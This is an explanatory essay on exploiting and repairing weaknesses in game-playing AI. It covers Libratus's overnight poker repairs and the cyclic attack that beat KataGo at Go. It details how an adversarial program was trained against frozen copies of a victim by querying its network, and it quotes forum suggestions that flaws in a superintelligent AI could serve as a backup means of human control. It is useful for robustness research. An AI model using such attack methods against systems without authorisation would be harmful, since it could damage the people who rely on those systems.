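# Repairing exploited weaknesses during a contest: can adaptive AI systems close blind spots faster than opponents find them?

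## Exploits, fixed systems and repairs during a contest

Computer programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker can still have weaknesses, meaning kinds of situations in which they reliably play badly. An opponent who finds a weakness may gain an exploit, which is a repeatable way to reach such a situation and profit from it. Marcus recounts in *David beats Go-liath* that early in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program with an exploit he had studied beforehand. The parameters of the program's neural network, called its weights, were frozen during use, so it could not learn from one game to the next. By contrast, in 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four professionals while recomputing parts of its strategy each night of the match.

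Do exploits like Pelrine's depend on the target system staying the same? Could a system that repairs its own weaknesses do so faster than people discover them? These questions also matter outside games. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point to automated trading and critical infrastructure as areas where attackers would have good reason to look for exploits.

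### Average strength and worst-case strength

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the terms. The loser of each round gives the winner one point, and no points change hands on a tie. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose Ann throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 point per round. No other strategy gains more against her, so always throwing paper is the best exploit of Ann's habit.

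Exploitability measures how bad such a habit is. It is the amount by which a strategy does worse against its worst-case opponent than optimal play would do against its own:

exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

Here u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against an opponent's strategy t, and v, the value of the game, is what optimal play can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, because a player who throws each sign a third of the time breaks even against everyone. Ann's worst case is −1/4, so her exploitability is 1/4. If both players throw each sign a third of the time, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. The drawback is that a player who throws each sign equally often also gains nothing from Ann's preference for rock.

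If Ann joins a club whose members favour scissors as heavily as she favours rock, the same habit wins her an average of 1/16 point per round, and she builds a winning record. Average strength depends on which opponents a player meets. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of worst-case strength, which depends only on the player's strategy.

Go programs show the same split on a much larger scale. According to a conversation in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the professional Shin Jinseo started a game against a Go program about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so the program gained about 7 points on him. That is a rough measure of its average strength. Yet an amateur with the right exploit can beat programs of this class. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that strong Go programs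 are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Training may not close that gap by itself. These programs learn through self-play, in which a program plays many games against copies of itself, and a copy ought to punish any bad habit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, but real self-play may not, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to another, a learner can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors. Go has a cycle of this kind, in which KataGo beats professionals, a program trained only to attack KataGo beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the attacking program.

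### What the Go results imply for stronger AI

Gleave and his co-authors, who built the attack that Pelrine learned, see the result as a warning about AI in general. A program well above every human champion had a blind spot simple enough for a person to learn to exploit, although many people had expected such weaknesses to disappear once systems became capable enough. Gleave and his co-authors conclude that worst-case robustness lags behind average capability, and that powerful future systems may still fail in surprising ways.

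Others find the result hopeful, because if an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program, people might also find ways to beat AI systems far more capable than themselves. One commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, expects the first superintelligent AI to have "multiple such holes" and suggests that people could use them as a backup means of control.

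Before the Go attack, Casper (2020) proposed in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system may keep weaknesses that lead it into obviously bad decisions when an adversary sets up the right situation. His "Achilles heel" is a flaw that design or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes failures in rare situations but little or no harm in ordinary ones. In one of his examples, an agent always picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. A predictor with the agent's source code offers it two boxes, with a loss of $1 in the box the predictor expects it to choose and $3 in the other. The contents add up to $2, so whatever odds the agent assigns, at least one box looks worth $1 or more. The agent agrees to play, loses a dollar, and agrees to play again, because losing doesn't change the rule it uses to decide.

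That example illustrates a weakness that survives experience, but stability is part of Casper's definition, and the paper does not show that a system able to change its own rule would keep the bad one. Casper himself gives a reason to doubt that it would. He notes that in Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle where a predictor rewards agents it expects to turn down some of the money on offer, the same kind of agent would choose to overwrite its own code to stop reasoning this way.

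Others reply that Pelrine's opponent could not learn from a loss. One participant in the discussion under *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* says that human experts who lose to a trick remember it or hear about it, while the program keeps losing until someone retrains it. The post similarly says that professionals "probably wouldn't fall for it twice". Several participants imagine giving a human champion the program's handicap, for instance by wiping the champion's memory after every game and playing on for as long as it takes. This might reveal a blind spot in the human too. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from the same year, someone argues that if a player found a winning trick by querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, it would be doubtful to claim that the player had beaten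 him. The argument extends to an AI that keeps retraining itself, since outsiders may never get a stable copy to practise on.

The hopeful inference from the Go games requires that a weakness exists, that someone finds it, that a person can carry out the exploit, and that the weakness is still there when they try. Pelrine's wins show that, in Go, a weakness existed and a person could exploit it. But a program found the weakness by training against a static version of KataGo, and the weakness remained because the weights were frozen. The games are therefore weak evidence about a system that changes.

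This reply also has gaps, because remembering a loss is not the same as knowing how to avoid the next one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion observes that people stuck in abusive relationships may fail to adapt even after suffering the same manipulation many times. According to the post, there was no known way to protect an AI against such an attack without letting it play against the attack many times, "after which a different adversarial policy can be found". In some contests, a single loss is decisive, so a lesson learned from it comes too late. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, warned in Scientific American that the results only superficially suggest a lasting human advantage. He thinks they mainly show how poorly people understand the systems they build.

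### What can change during a contest

Much of this argument depends on what "fixed" means, and people apply the word to quite different systems. At least four things can change during a contest, and a system may allow some of these changes without the others.

The quickest form of adaptation is the search a program runs before each move. Gleave and colleagues describe a program like KataGo as a combination of intuition and simulation. A neural network proposes promising moves, a search procedure plays out what might follow each of them, and the network's estimate of who is winning lets the search stop before the end of the game. Go players measure the amount of search in "visits", the number of positions the program examines. A participant in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reasonably objects that a program which searches is not strictly a fixed strategy,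 since the search improves on the network's first choice during play. But the search improves only that move and leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the program starts the next game with the same intuition.

Memory of earlier rounds lasts longer. Suppose Ann keeps a tally and always throws whatever beats her opponent's most common sign so far. Against someone who always throws paper, she will throw scissors from the second round on. Her rule never changes, but this still counts as online adaptation, which means any change in a system's behaviour during a contest in response to events in that contest. A language model with frozen weights can do something similar when the earlier part of a conversation influences its next answer. Whether to call this learning is a matter of taste. One participant in the LessWrong discussion would keep the word for changes to the weights, and sees the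 other process as pointing the model to a task.

A system can also update its strategy or its weights. Ann does this if she stops favoring rock and throws the three signs evenly from then on. She keeps the change against later opponents, including those who never saw her habit. Libratus's nightly recomputation is an update of this kind, as would be further training of a neural network between games.

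Finally, the makers can redesign the system. They can write a new rule by hand, change the network's structure, or choose new training material. Wu described a change in training material in the discussion of the Go attack. People had chosen to start a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing the formation that the program misjudged. After two months, the network's predictions in many such positions had changed dramatically and were still improving.

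That last case shows why it helps to ask who made a repair (or patch), meaning any change intended to remove a particular weakness. In May 1997, the rules of the chess match between IBM's computer Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, let IBM's engineers modify the program between games. The engineers said they corrected weaknesses that earlier games had shown, but Deep Blue did not work out those corrections itself. A repair by engineers proves that someone can fix the weakness, perhaps quickly, but not that the system would have found it without them. A forecast about AI that nobody supervises closely depends on whether the system can find such weaknesses itself.

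### The steps of a repair

Whoever does the work, a deliberate repair goes through roughly the same five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Notice the weakness. Ann's score is a slow guide. Against constant paper she loses 1/4 point per round on average, and it takes about 43 rounds before the expected loss reaches twice the normal scatter of results between even players. Her opponent's moves give the game away much sooner, since an even player would throw ten papers in a row less than once in 50,000 attempts. A system that looks only at results may therefore need far more losses than one that also watches how it loses.

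2. Choose what to repair. A system may have many weaknesses and too little time or computing power to work on all of them. It may also blame the wrong one. Ann could decide that her opponent is reading her face, and wear a mask while still throwing too much rock.

3. Compute a better response. If Ann switches to constant scissors, she wins a full point per round for as long as her opponent sticks to paper, but her exploitability rises from 1/4 to 1, because constant rock now beats her every time. If she throws the signs evenly, she stops losing and gives up the chance to win anything back. Both changes remove the old weakness, and only one of them leaves her safe against a new opponent.

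4. Test the repair, both against the original exploit and against other ones. Gleave and colleagues first found an attack that tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on the scoring rules in use. They wrote a patch by hand that kept KataGo from passing in unfavourable positions. Then they went on training their attacking program against the patched version, and it found the quite different attack that Pelrine later learned. Had they tested the patch only against the first attack, it would have looked like a complete success.

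5. Deploy the repaired version. Until it is in play the opponent goes on profiting, so the cost of a weakness is roughly the loss per round multiplied by the number of rounds that pass during all five steps. If Ann relies on her score to notice the problem and completes the other steps instantly, her habit has already cost her about 11 points.

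## How Libratus repaired its poker strategy overnight

Libratus went through most of those five steps without an engineer choosing the repairs. Each night of the match, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh sorted the bets that four professionals had made that day, picked a few that the program's strategy did not cover, and worked out responses for the next morning. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who developed Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, describe its three modules in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. One computes a strategy before the match, another refines that strategy during a hand, and the third, the self-improver, makes the overnight repairs.

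The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. "No-limit" means a player can bet up to their whole stack, which in this match was 20,000 chips at the start of every hand. Two forced bets, the small blind of 50 chips and the big blind of 100, start the pot. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), so 10 mbb/hand here is one chip per hand.

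### A strategy for a smaller game

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for any computer to visit them all. Brown and Sandholm therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, and used the solution, which they call the blueprint strategy, as a guide to the full game. The abstraction had about 10^12 decision points, according to *Libratus*, a short paper that accompanied a demonstration of the program.

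Part of the reduction came from treating similar hands as identical. The abstraction kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds but sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million groups. The rest of the reduction came from leaving out bet sizes. A player may have nearly 20,000 possible actions at a given point, and the abstraction kept only a few, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier poker programs had often used. This short list is the action abstraction, and a bet missing from it is an off-tree bet.

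To solve the abstraction, Libratus played simulated hands against itself and kept a running total of regret for each option. Regret is how much better that option would have done than the mix of options the program was using. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by throwing each sign a third of the time and its opponent throws paper. The player's mix earns 0 on average, while rock would have lost a point, paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point. The player adds −1, 0 and +1 to the three totals and then favours scissors. If both players learn this way, their choices may keep cycling, but their average strategies over time approach a Nash equilibrium. Libratus skipped most of the simulations that followed hopeless options, which made the method about three times faster.

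The blueprint is in effect a huge table of the probability of each action in each situation. Libratus played from this table and calculations based on it, not a neural network, so the term "frozen weights" applies only by analogy. But without the self-improver, the table would have stayed the same throughout the match, and the professionals could have practised against it for 20 days.

### Solving the rest of a hand during play

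By the third betting round at the latest, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, which Brown and Sandholm call a subgame. This calculation treated each combination of cards separately. In a process called nested subgame solving, Libratus repeated the calculation after each bet by the opponent, using the exact size of the bet, so no bet in the later rounds stayed off-tree for long.

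Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't analyse an endgame without knowing how the players got there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin game. The first player sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it, gaining 50 cents for heads or losing 50 cents for tails, or keep it and have the second player guess the side. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The second player's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time, because keeping the coin then pays the first player as much on average as selling it, whichever way it landed. If the sale prices for heads and tails were swapped, the best plan would be to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing would be the same.

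One shortcut, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to this point. Suppose the blueprint has the first player keep the coin three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A kept coin is then heads with probability 60%, so always guessing heads seems best for the second player. But the first player can then sell every heads and keep every tails, gaining an average of 75 cents a game. In tests on three simplified poker games, the shortcut greatly reduced exploitability in two but raised it from 41 to 397 mbb/hand in the third.

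The safer method lets the imagined opponent take a set payoff instead of playing on. For each hand the opponent might hold, that payoff is the blueprint's estimate of what the hand is worth in the subgame. The program then looks for a strategy that makes playing on as unattractive as possible, even for the hand that does best against that strategy. In the same three games, this method cut exploitability to about a quarter of its original level or less. Brown and Sandholm also prove that if each estimate is off by at most Δ, the new strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available for those subgames.

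Libratus could also take account of an opponent's earlier mistakes. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Sandholm describes an opponent who loses $372 through an error. Libratus can then choose from strategies that risk giving back up to that amount, because it will still be no worse off than before the error. In practice, it used the unsafe method once, on first reaching the third round, and the safe method after that.

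Brown and Sandholm also made Libratus harder to study by changing its bet sizes between hands. At the first subgame of each hand, the program raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%. The professionals would therefore have faced a changing opponent even without any repairs, although the random changes did not depend on how they played.

### What rounding cost in the early rounds

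In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed the blueprint, which already treated every hand separately there. Calculating a strategy during play would have required heavy simplification because so much of the hand remained, and Brown and Sandholm judged that it would probably not have improved on the blueprint. The blueprint had no exact response to bet sizes it didn't include, so Libratus rounded such bets to a nearby size and responded to that instead.

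A single bluff shows why rounding matters. Suppose the pot holds 200 chips and the opponent bets 100 with a hand that cannot improve and will lose if Libratus calls. The bluff wins 200 chips if Libratus folds and loses 100 if it calls. If Libratus calls with probability c, the bluff earns on average

(1 − c) × 200 − c × 100

chips, which comes to zero when c is 2/3. For a bet of b chips into a pot of P, the calling rate that makes a bluff break even is P/(P + b), so larger bets call for fewer calls.

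Suppose the action abstraction contains a bet of 150 but not 100, so Libratus treats a bet of 100 as 150. It calls 200/350 of the time, or 57.1%, when it should call 66.7%. The bluff now earns 0.429 × 200 − 0.571 × 100, or about 28.6 chips, and the opponent can make it with any worthless hand. If Libratus instead treats a bet of 150 as 100, it calls too often, and an unbeatable hand earns the opponent about 14 extra chips. The loss almost disappears when the sizes are close, and a bluff of 100 that Libratus treats as 101 earns less than one chip.

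Real hands are more complicated, because cards can improve and the betting continues. Brown and Sandholm therefore measured the damage in a simplified poker game, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Players could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it, but one player's strategy left out the three-quarter bet. When that player rounded the missing bet to a nearby size, the strategy's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand. Someone who folds every hand in ordinary heads-up hold'em loses 750 mbb/hand. Nested subgame solving reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/hand.

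Libratus probably lost much less than that from rounding, because the bet sizes on its list for the early rounds were close together. But the experiment shows that a patient opponent could gain a lot from a badly placed gap between sizes.

### The nightly calculation

Each day the self-improver pooled all four professionals' bets from the first betting round. It then ranked the sizes missing from the abstraction by how often the players had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the abstraction. Suppose the abstraction contained raises to 300 and 400 chips, and the professionals had raised to 310 five hundred times and to 350 four hundred times. Multiplying the two measures, which is one simple way to combine them, gives 310 a score of 5,000 and 350 a score of 20,000. The raise to 350 would then rank first, even though the players had used it less often.

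Libratus took the top k bet sizes from this ranking and computed a strategy for the play that followed each one. Brown and Sandholm set k to 3 because the computer could typically solve three to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. In the morning, the program added to the blueprint the sizes whose calculations had converged, meaning that further computation no longer changed the answer much. Libratus then used the new strategy whenever an opponent made that bet or a similar one. Aupperlee reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that big holes sometimes took more than a day to repair.

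Repairs took a lot of computation. Self-improvement used about 3 million core hours over the whole project (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour), roughly as much as subgame solving and half as much as the blueprint. At three bet sizes a night, that is about 50,000 core hours per repair.

Brown and Sandholm wanted to avoid repairs like Ann's switch to constant scissors, which would have left her open to a new exploit. They looked for equilibrium play after the new bet, because such play should hold up against any opponent, and did not try to profit from the professionals' mistakes. They note that exploiting an opponent usually makes a program exploitable in turn, though some conservative methods avoid this.

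Libratus used two forms of repair, which made different assumptions about the opponent. The first let the opponent choose between the new bet size and a default one. A real opponent might raise to 350 only with strong hands and use a different size with weak ones, and a good response has to allow for that. The second form left out the default size. The resulting response could rely on the opponent making the new bet with a wide mix of hands, and would do worse against someone who made it selectively. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this form could seem "more risky and even exploitative". To limit the risk, Libratus used it only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time.

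The safeguard required the program to track how often opponents used a bet. In *Science AMA Series* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the developers wrote that the AI "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent". That is true of the cards the professionals revealed, which the program never examined, but it is too strong for bet sizes. In their main paper, they wrote more carefully that Libratus did not exploit opponents "to a first approximation".

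### Counting bets instead of losses

The published method for repairing Libratus's strategy ranks bet sizes without looking at who won the hands. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm defines a hole as an action outside the abstraction, which in poker means a missing bet size. But in *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release from the end of the match, he said that an algorithm analysed the holes the professionals had "identified and exploited". A reader could easily conclude from this that Libratus detected where it was losing chips and fixed those parts of its play. A later university release, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), refers more accurately to "potential holes".

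Libratus found candidates for repair faster by ignoring results, because poker results are very noisy. The final margin and its p-value imply that the result of a single hand typically varied by about 1,400 chips. Libratus would have needed to face the 28.6-chip bluff nearly 10,000 times before its losses exceeded twice the normal scatter, the standard used for Ann's score. The four professionals together played only about 6,000 hands a day. But if they used an unusual bet size a few hundred times, it would show up in the count that same evening.

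But the method could miss a serious weakness. A bet the professionals rarely made might win them a lot of money and still never reach the top three. If Libratus responded badly to a bet size already in its abstraction, the problem would not appear in the ranking. Libratus could also spend a night on a popular bet that had lost it almost no money. Brown and Sandholm had decided in advance what kind of weakness the program would look for, and Libratus selected only among examples of that kind.

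The published procedure checks that a calculation has converged before adding the result to the blueprint, but it doesn't include trial games against opponents who vary the exploit, so the repair's safety depends mainly on the equilibrium calculation.

### The match as the players saw it

From January 11 to January 30, 2017, four heads-up specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus at a casino in Pittsburgh. They shared a prize pool of $200,000, with bigger shares for those who did better. Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/hand, and beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, so luck would very rarely produce such a margin between equal players. The calculation treats hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match.

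The professionals were looking for weaknesses too. Every evening they reviewed the day's hands, using data from the university, and compared notes. *Artificial intelligence takes on the poker pros, and wins* (Overly, 2017) reports that they became convinced that odd bet sizes tripped up the program, but that the weakness vanished within a day or two. Halfway through the match, Chou said that any weakness the players found "disappears the next day" (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*).

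These accounts fit the published method well. The self-improver looked for odd bets in the first round, and four players making the same one all day would push it up the ranking. Their teamwork probably helped determine which weaknesses Libratus repaired.

But luck could have produced the same experience. If Libratus had been equally strong throughout, it would have won an average of about 88,000 chips a day, with a typical variation of about 108,000, and the professionals would have come out ahead on about one day in five. If they had tried a new bet on one of those days, they would have seemed to have found a weakness, and an ordinary result the next day would have made it seem that Libratus had fixed it. Kim told Aupperlee that whenever the players thought they had found a hole, either they had been wrong or Libratus had patched it. McAulay said that without the software online players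 use to track statistics, he could not tell whether he was being paranoid.

It is hard to tell whether overnight repairs defeated the players' boldest plan. After the sixth day, the players were within about 50,000 chips of Libratus, and they decided to "three-bet" every hand, which means raising again after the opponent's first raise. Les said they had reason to expect one particular bet size to work well. They tried it the next day and lost heavily. An overnight repair could not have responded to that day's bets until the following morning. The players had chosen the size from earlier hands, so Libratus might already have repaired that weakness, but the plan might also have been bad from the start. Les and Kim conceded that they were also unlucky.

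### Did the repairs change the result?

If the repairs mattered a lot, Libratus should have won faster as the match went on. Running totals reported at the time allow a rough check. Card Player, a poker magazine, put the lead at 150,000 chips after nearly 9,000 hands and later at 159,000 after about 23,000. Spice and Allen give 459,154 after 49,240. Card Player's *Poker Pros Now Losing By Nearly 1 Million Chips Against Bot* puts the lead at nearly a million after almost 90,000 hands. TribLIVE's *No bluff supercomputer outwits humans in poker rematch* (2017) gives 1.56 million before the last day, when 4,200 hands remained according to Card Player's *Poker Bot Extends Already Huge Lead Going Into Final Day Of Contest*.

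The win rates below follow from those totals. The standard error, estimated from the p-value for the whole match, is the typical error due to luck.

| Hands | Chips won by Libratus | Win rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 9,000 | 150,000 | 170 | 150 |
| 9,000 to 23,000 | 9,000 | 10 | 120 |
| 23,000 to 49,240 | 300,000 | 110 | 90 |
| 49,240 to 90,000 | 540,000 | 130 | 70 |
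| 90,000 to 115,800 | 560,000 | 220 | 90 |
| Last 4,200 | 206,000 | 490 | 220 |

After the strong start, Libratus's win rate rises from each stretch to the next, as it would if the repairs were effective. Libratus won about 93 mbb/hand through the ninth day and about 185 after it. But even if the program's advantage never changed, luck would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

A real improvement could also have other causes. Spice and Allen report that the supercomputing centre assigned more machines to the match after it began, so Libratus may have had more computing power later on. The players were also getting tired. Near the end, Kim said he had played badly and made big mistakes out of frustration, and the group planned to rush through the remaining hands. However, the professionals had also had more time to learn how Libratus played, which would have helped them.

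Sandholm said that the human players also began to make more aggressive moves early in the hand, no doubt to avoid the later rounds, where the program was strongest. Libratus still rounded bets in the early rounds. The self-improver may therefore have helped more against these opponents than it would against players who bet in ordinary sizes.

None of the experiments in the main Libratus paper directly tests the overnight repairs by comparing the program with and without them, but they do measure the effect of subgame solving. Brown and Sandholm played several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 computer poker championship. The raw blueprint lost by 8 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 15. A version that used nested subgame solving won by 59, and the version with the full solving structure from the human match won by 63, each with a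 margin of 28. These gains did not depend on learning from the opponent overnight.

Testing the repairs against professionals would take many hands. If the repairs were worth 50 mbb/hand and luck played as large a part as in the 2017 match, each version would need to play about 630,000 hands, more than five times the length of that match, before the difference between them reached twice its standard error. A later statistical method that removes much of the luck would reduce this to about 70,000 hands for each version, which would still be expensive. The developers had the same problem with their next poker program. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that measuring the effect of each new technique separately would have cost too much.

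The developers' explanations put different weight on the repairs. Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that Libratus had better algorithms than its predecessor for planning ahead, refining play during a hand and fixing weaknesses. A later paper, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, calls nested solving "the key breakthrough" behind superhuman performance. The exploitability results and the games against Baby Tartanian8 support the paper's view, but neither measures how much the repairs helped against people looking for gaps.

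### Poker programs before and after Libratus

Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, played four professionals, including Les and Kim, in 2015. The humans won $732,713 over 80,000 hands, or about 92 mbb/hand (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Luck could account for enough of this margin that *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* (Science News) called the match a statistical draw.

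The swing from Claudico's loss to Libratus's win was nearly 240 mbb/hand, which is too large to put down to luck, but too much else changed to credit it to the self-improver. Half the human team was different. Claudico took over a million core hours to compute, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Claudico* (2015), while the Libratus project used about 25 million, including experiments. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, discusses lessons from the design of the contest and of the program, and both changed before the rematch. Libratus had also won 75,000 chips on the first day, before it had made any overnight repairs, although one day's result is weak evidence by itself.

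DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta, handled off-tree bets differently. It used a neural network to estimate how much a position was worth, so it could compute a response to the exact bet in the early rounds without calculating to the end of the hand. It therefore did not need to add missing bet sizes overnight, and Brown and Sandholm describe the self-improver as unique to Libratus. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program beat professionals over 44,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm, who were competitors, object that those players were not heads-up specialists and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. DeepStack's success shows that a program could beat professionals without overnight repairs, but not that it would have beaten the four players in Pittsburgh.

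Better evidence comes from Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player poker. It won 47.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. The pool of 13 opponents included all four who had lost to Libratus. Pluribus probably had no self-improver. The list of its new techniques does not include one, although that list covers only differences from earlier programs and might omit an inherited module. The description of its hardware covers computing the blueprint and playing, but not repairs. However, six-player poker is a different game, and 10,000 hands gave the professionals much less time to search for weaknesses than the Libratus match did.

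Pluribus's most important advance was a less computationally demanding way to stop calculations partway through a hand, which made it practical to search from the second betting round. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) later reached superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em with ReBeL, which combines learning from self-play with search during both training and play. These programs extended search into parts of the game where Libratus had relied on its blueprint. A program that can compute a response to the exact bet it faces can do so during the hand, without an opponent first using that bet for a day.

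## Whether an exploit needs a fixed target: the attack on Go programs

An exploit can depend on a fixed target in two ways. Finding it may take many trials against a system that keeps responding the same way, and the weakness must still be there when the opponent tries to use it. Libratus's nightly repairs could have interfered with both, since a bet that worked one day might fail the next, and the players would have to search again.

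Ann's games of rock-paper-scissors show that an opponent can exploit a player whose habits keep changing. An opponent who only watches her play needs about 32 rounds before her surplus of rock reaches twice the standard deviation expected from random play. If she picked a new favourite sign every 20 rounds, the opponent would rarely be sure of her current habit. But if a friend of hers told the opponent each choice in advance, the opponent could profit from the first round.

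The attack on KataGo was also much harder to find than to use. Finding it took about a million training games against frozen copies of the program. A person could then use it without a copy to practise on, and it worked against programs with entirely different weights.

### Training against frozen copies

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the victim is the program under attack, and the adversary is the program the attacker trains to beat it. The attacker can run a copy of the victim, show its neural network any board position, and see which moves the network favours, but can't read the network's weights. Anyone can get this much access to KataGo by downloading it. The victim never learned from its games against the adversary, so after a trick worked once, the adversary could try it thousands more times.

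Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on its own moves, rather than on both sides' moves as in self-play, because they wanted it to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. They also controlled when its target changed during training. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so they began with an early, weak snapshot from KataGo's training history. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later snapshot. Once it reached the latest network, they raised the amount of search the victim used, in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

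The adversary also searched differently from KataGo. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense against a similar opponent. The adversary's search used its own network for its own moves, but queried the victim's network at positions where the victim would move next. An ordinary search would discard a trap that any good player would avoid, because it would predict that the opponent avoids it. Querying the victim's network can show that this particular opponent would not avoid it.

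Those queries captured only the victim's first choice of move, without any search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran the victim's full search at each of those points. This version predicts the victim better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses, so they kept it mainly for side experiments.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. That is at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo's latest network. The figure is an upper limit because Wang and colleagues could estimate only a minimum for KataGo's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power by the same estimate, already won 94% of its games against a victim using 4,096 visits.

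The table shows how the final adversary performed against the latest KataGo network at the time. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the decline from 97% is too large to be chance.

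A person playing ten games a day would need about 277 years to play as many games as the adversary did in training. People may have quicker ways to find a weakness than trial and error on that scale, but apparently nobody had found this one. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this weakness.

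### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Stones don't move once they are placed. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and if the opponent fills them all, the group comes off the board.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker first builds a small group in an area that the victim controls. The victim surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, while the attacker places stones around the outside of the ring. The victim fails to respond to this threat, so the attacker can fill the ring's liberties one at a time and capture the whole ring, which is often large enough to decide the game.

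A Go expert on the research team analyzed one such game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began building the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

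The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the trap. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a web page that accompanies the research, it usually wins by more than 100 points, but it can lose by more than 200 when the trap fails.

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the program misjudges rings because its network counts liberties in a way that fails on them, though it works for almost every other shape. The network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. Along a line of stones, the totals from each end never overlap, so adding them gives the right answer. Around a ring, a total can travel back to where it started, and the network may count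 the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have 12 or 18, and so seem to be in no danger.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general picture, if not in every detail. When he edited problem positions to break the ring but left the rest of the fight much the same, the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues found consistent evidence inside the network, where changing a single stone to break a ring had little effect on the earlier layers but caused large differences in a few parts of the 26th. These tests are strong evidence that the ring shape triggers the error, but they don't establish that the network double-counts liberties.

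Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A program that learns from ordinary self-play would gain little by learning to judge them properly.

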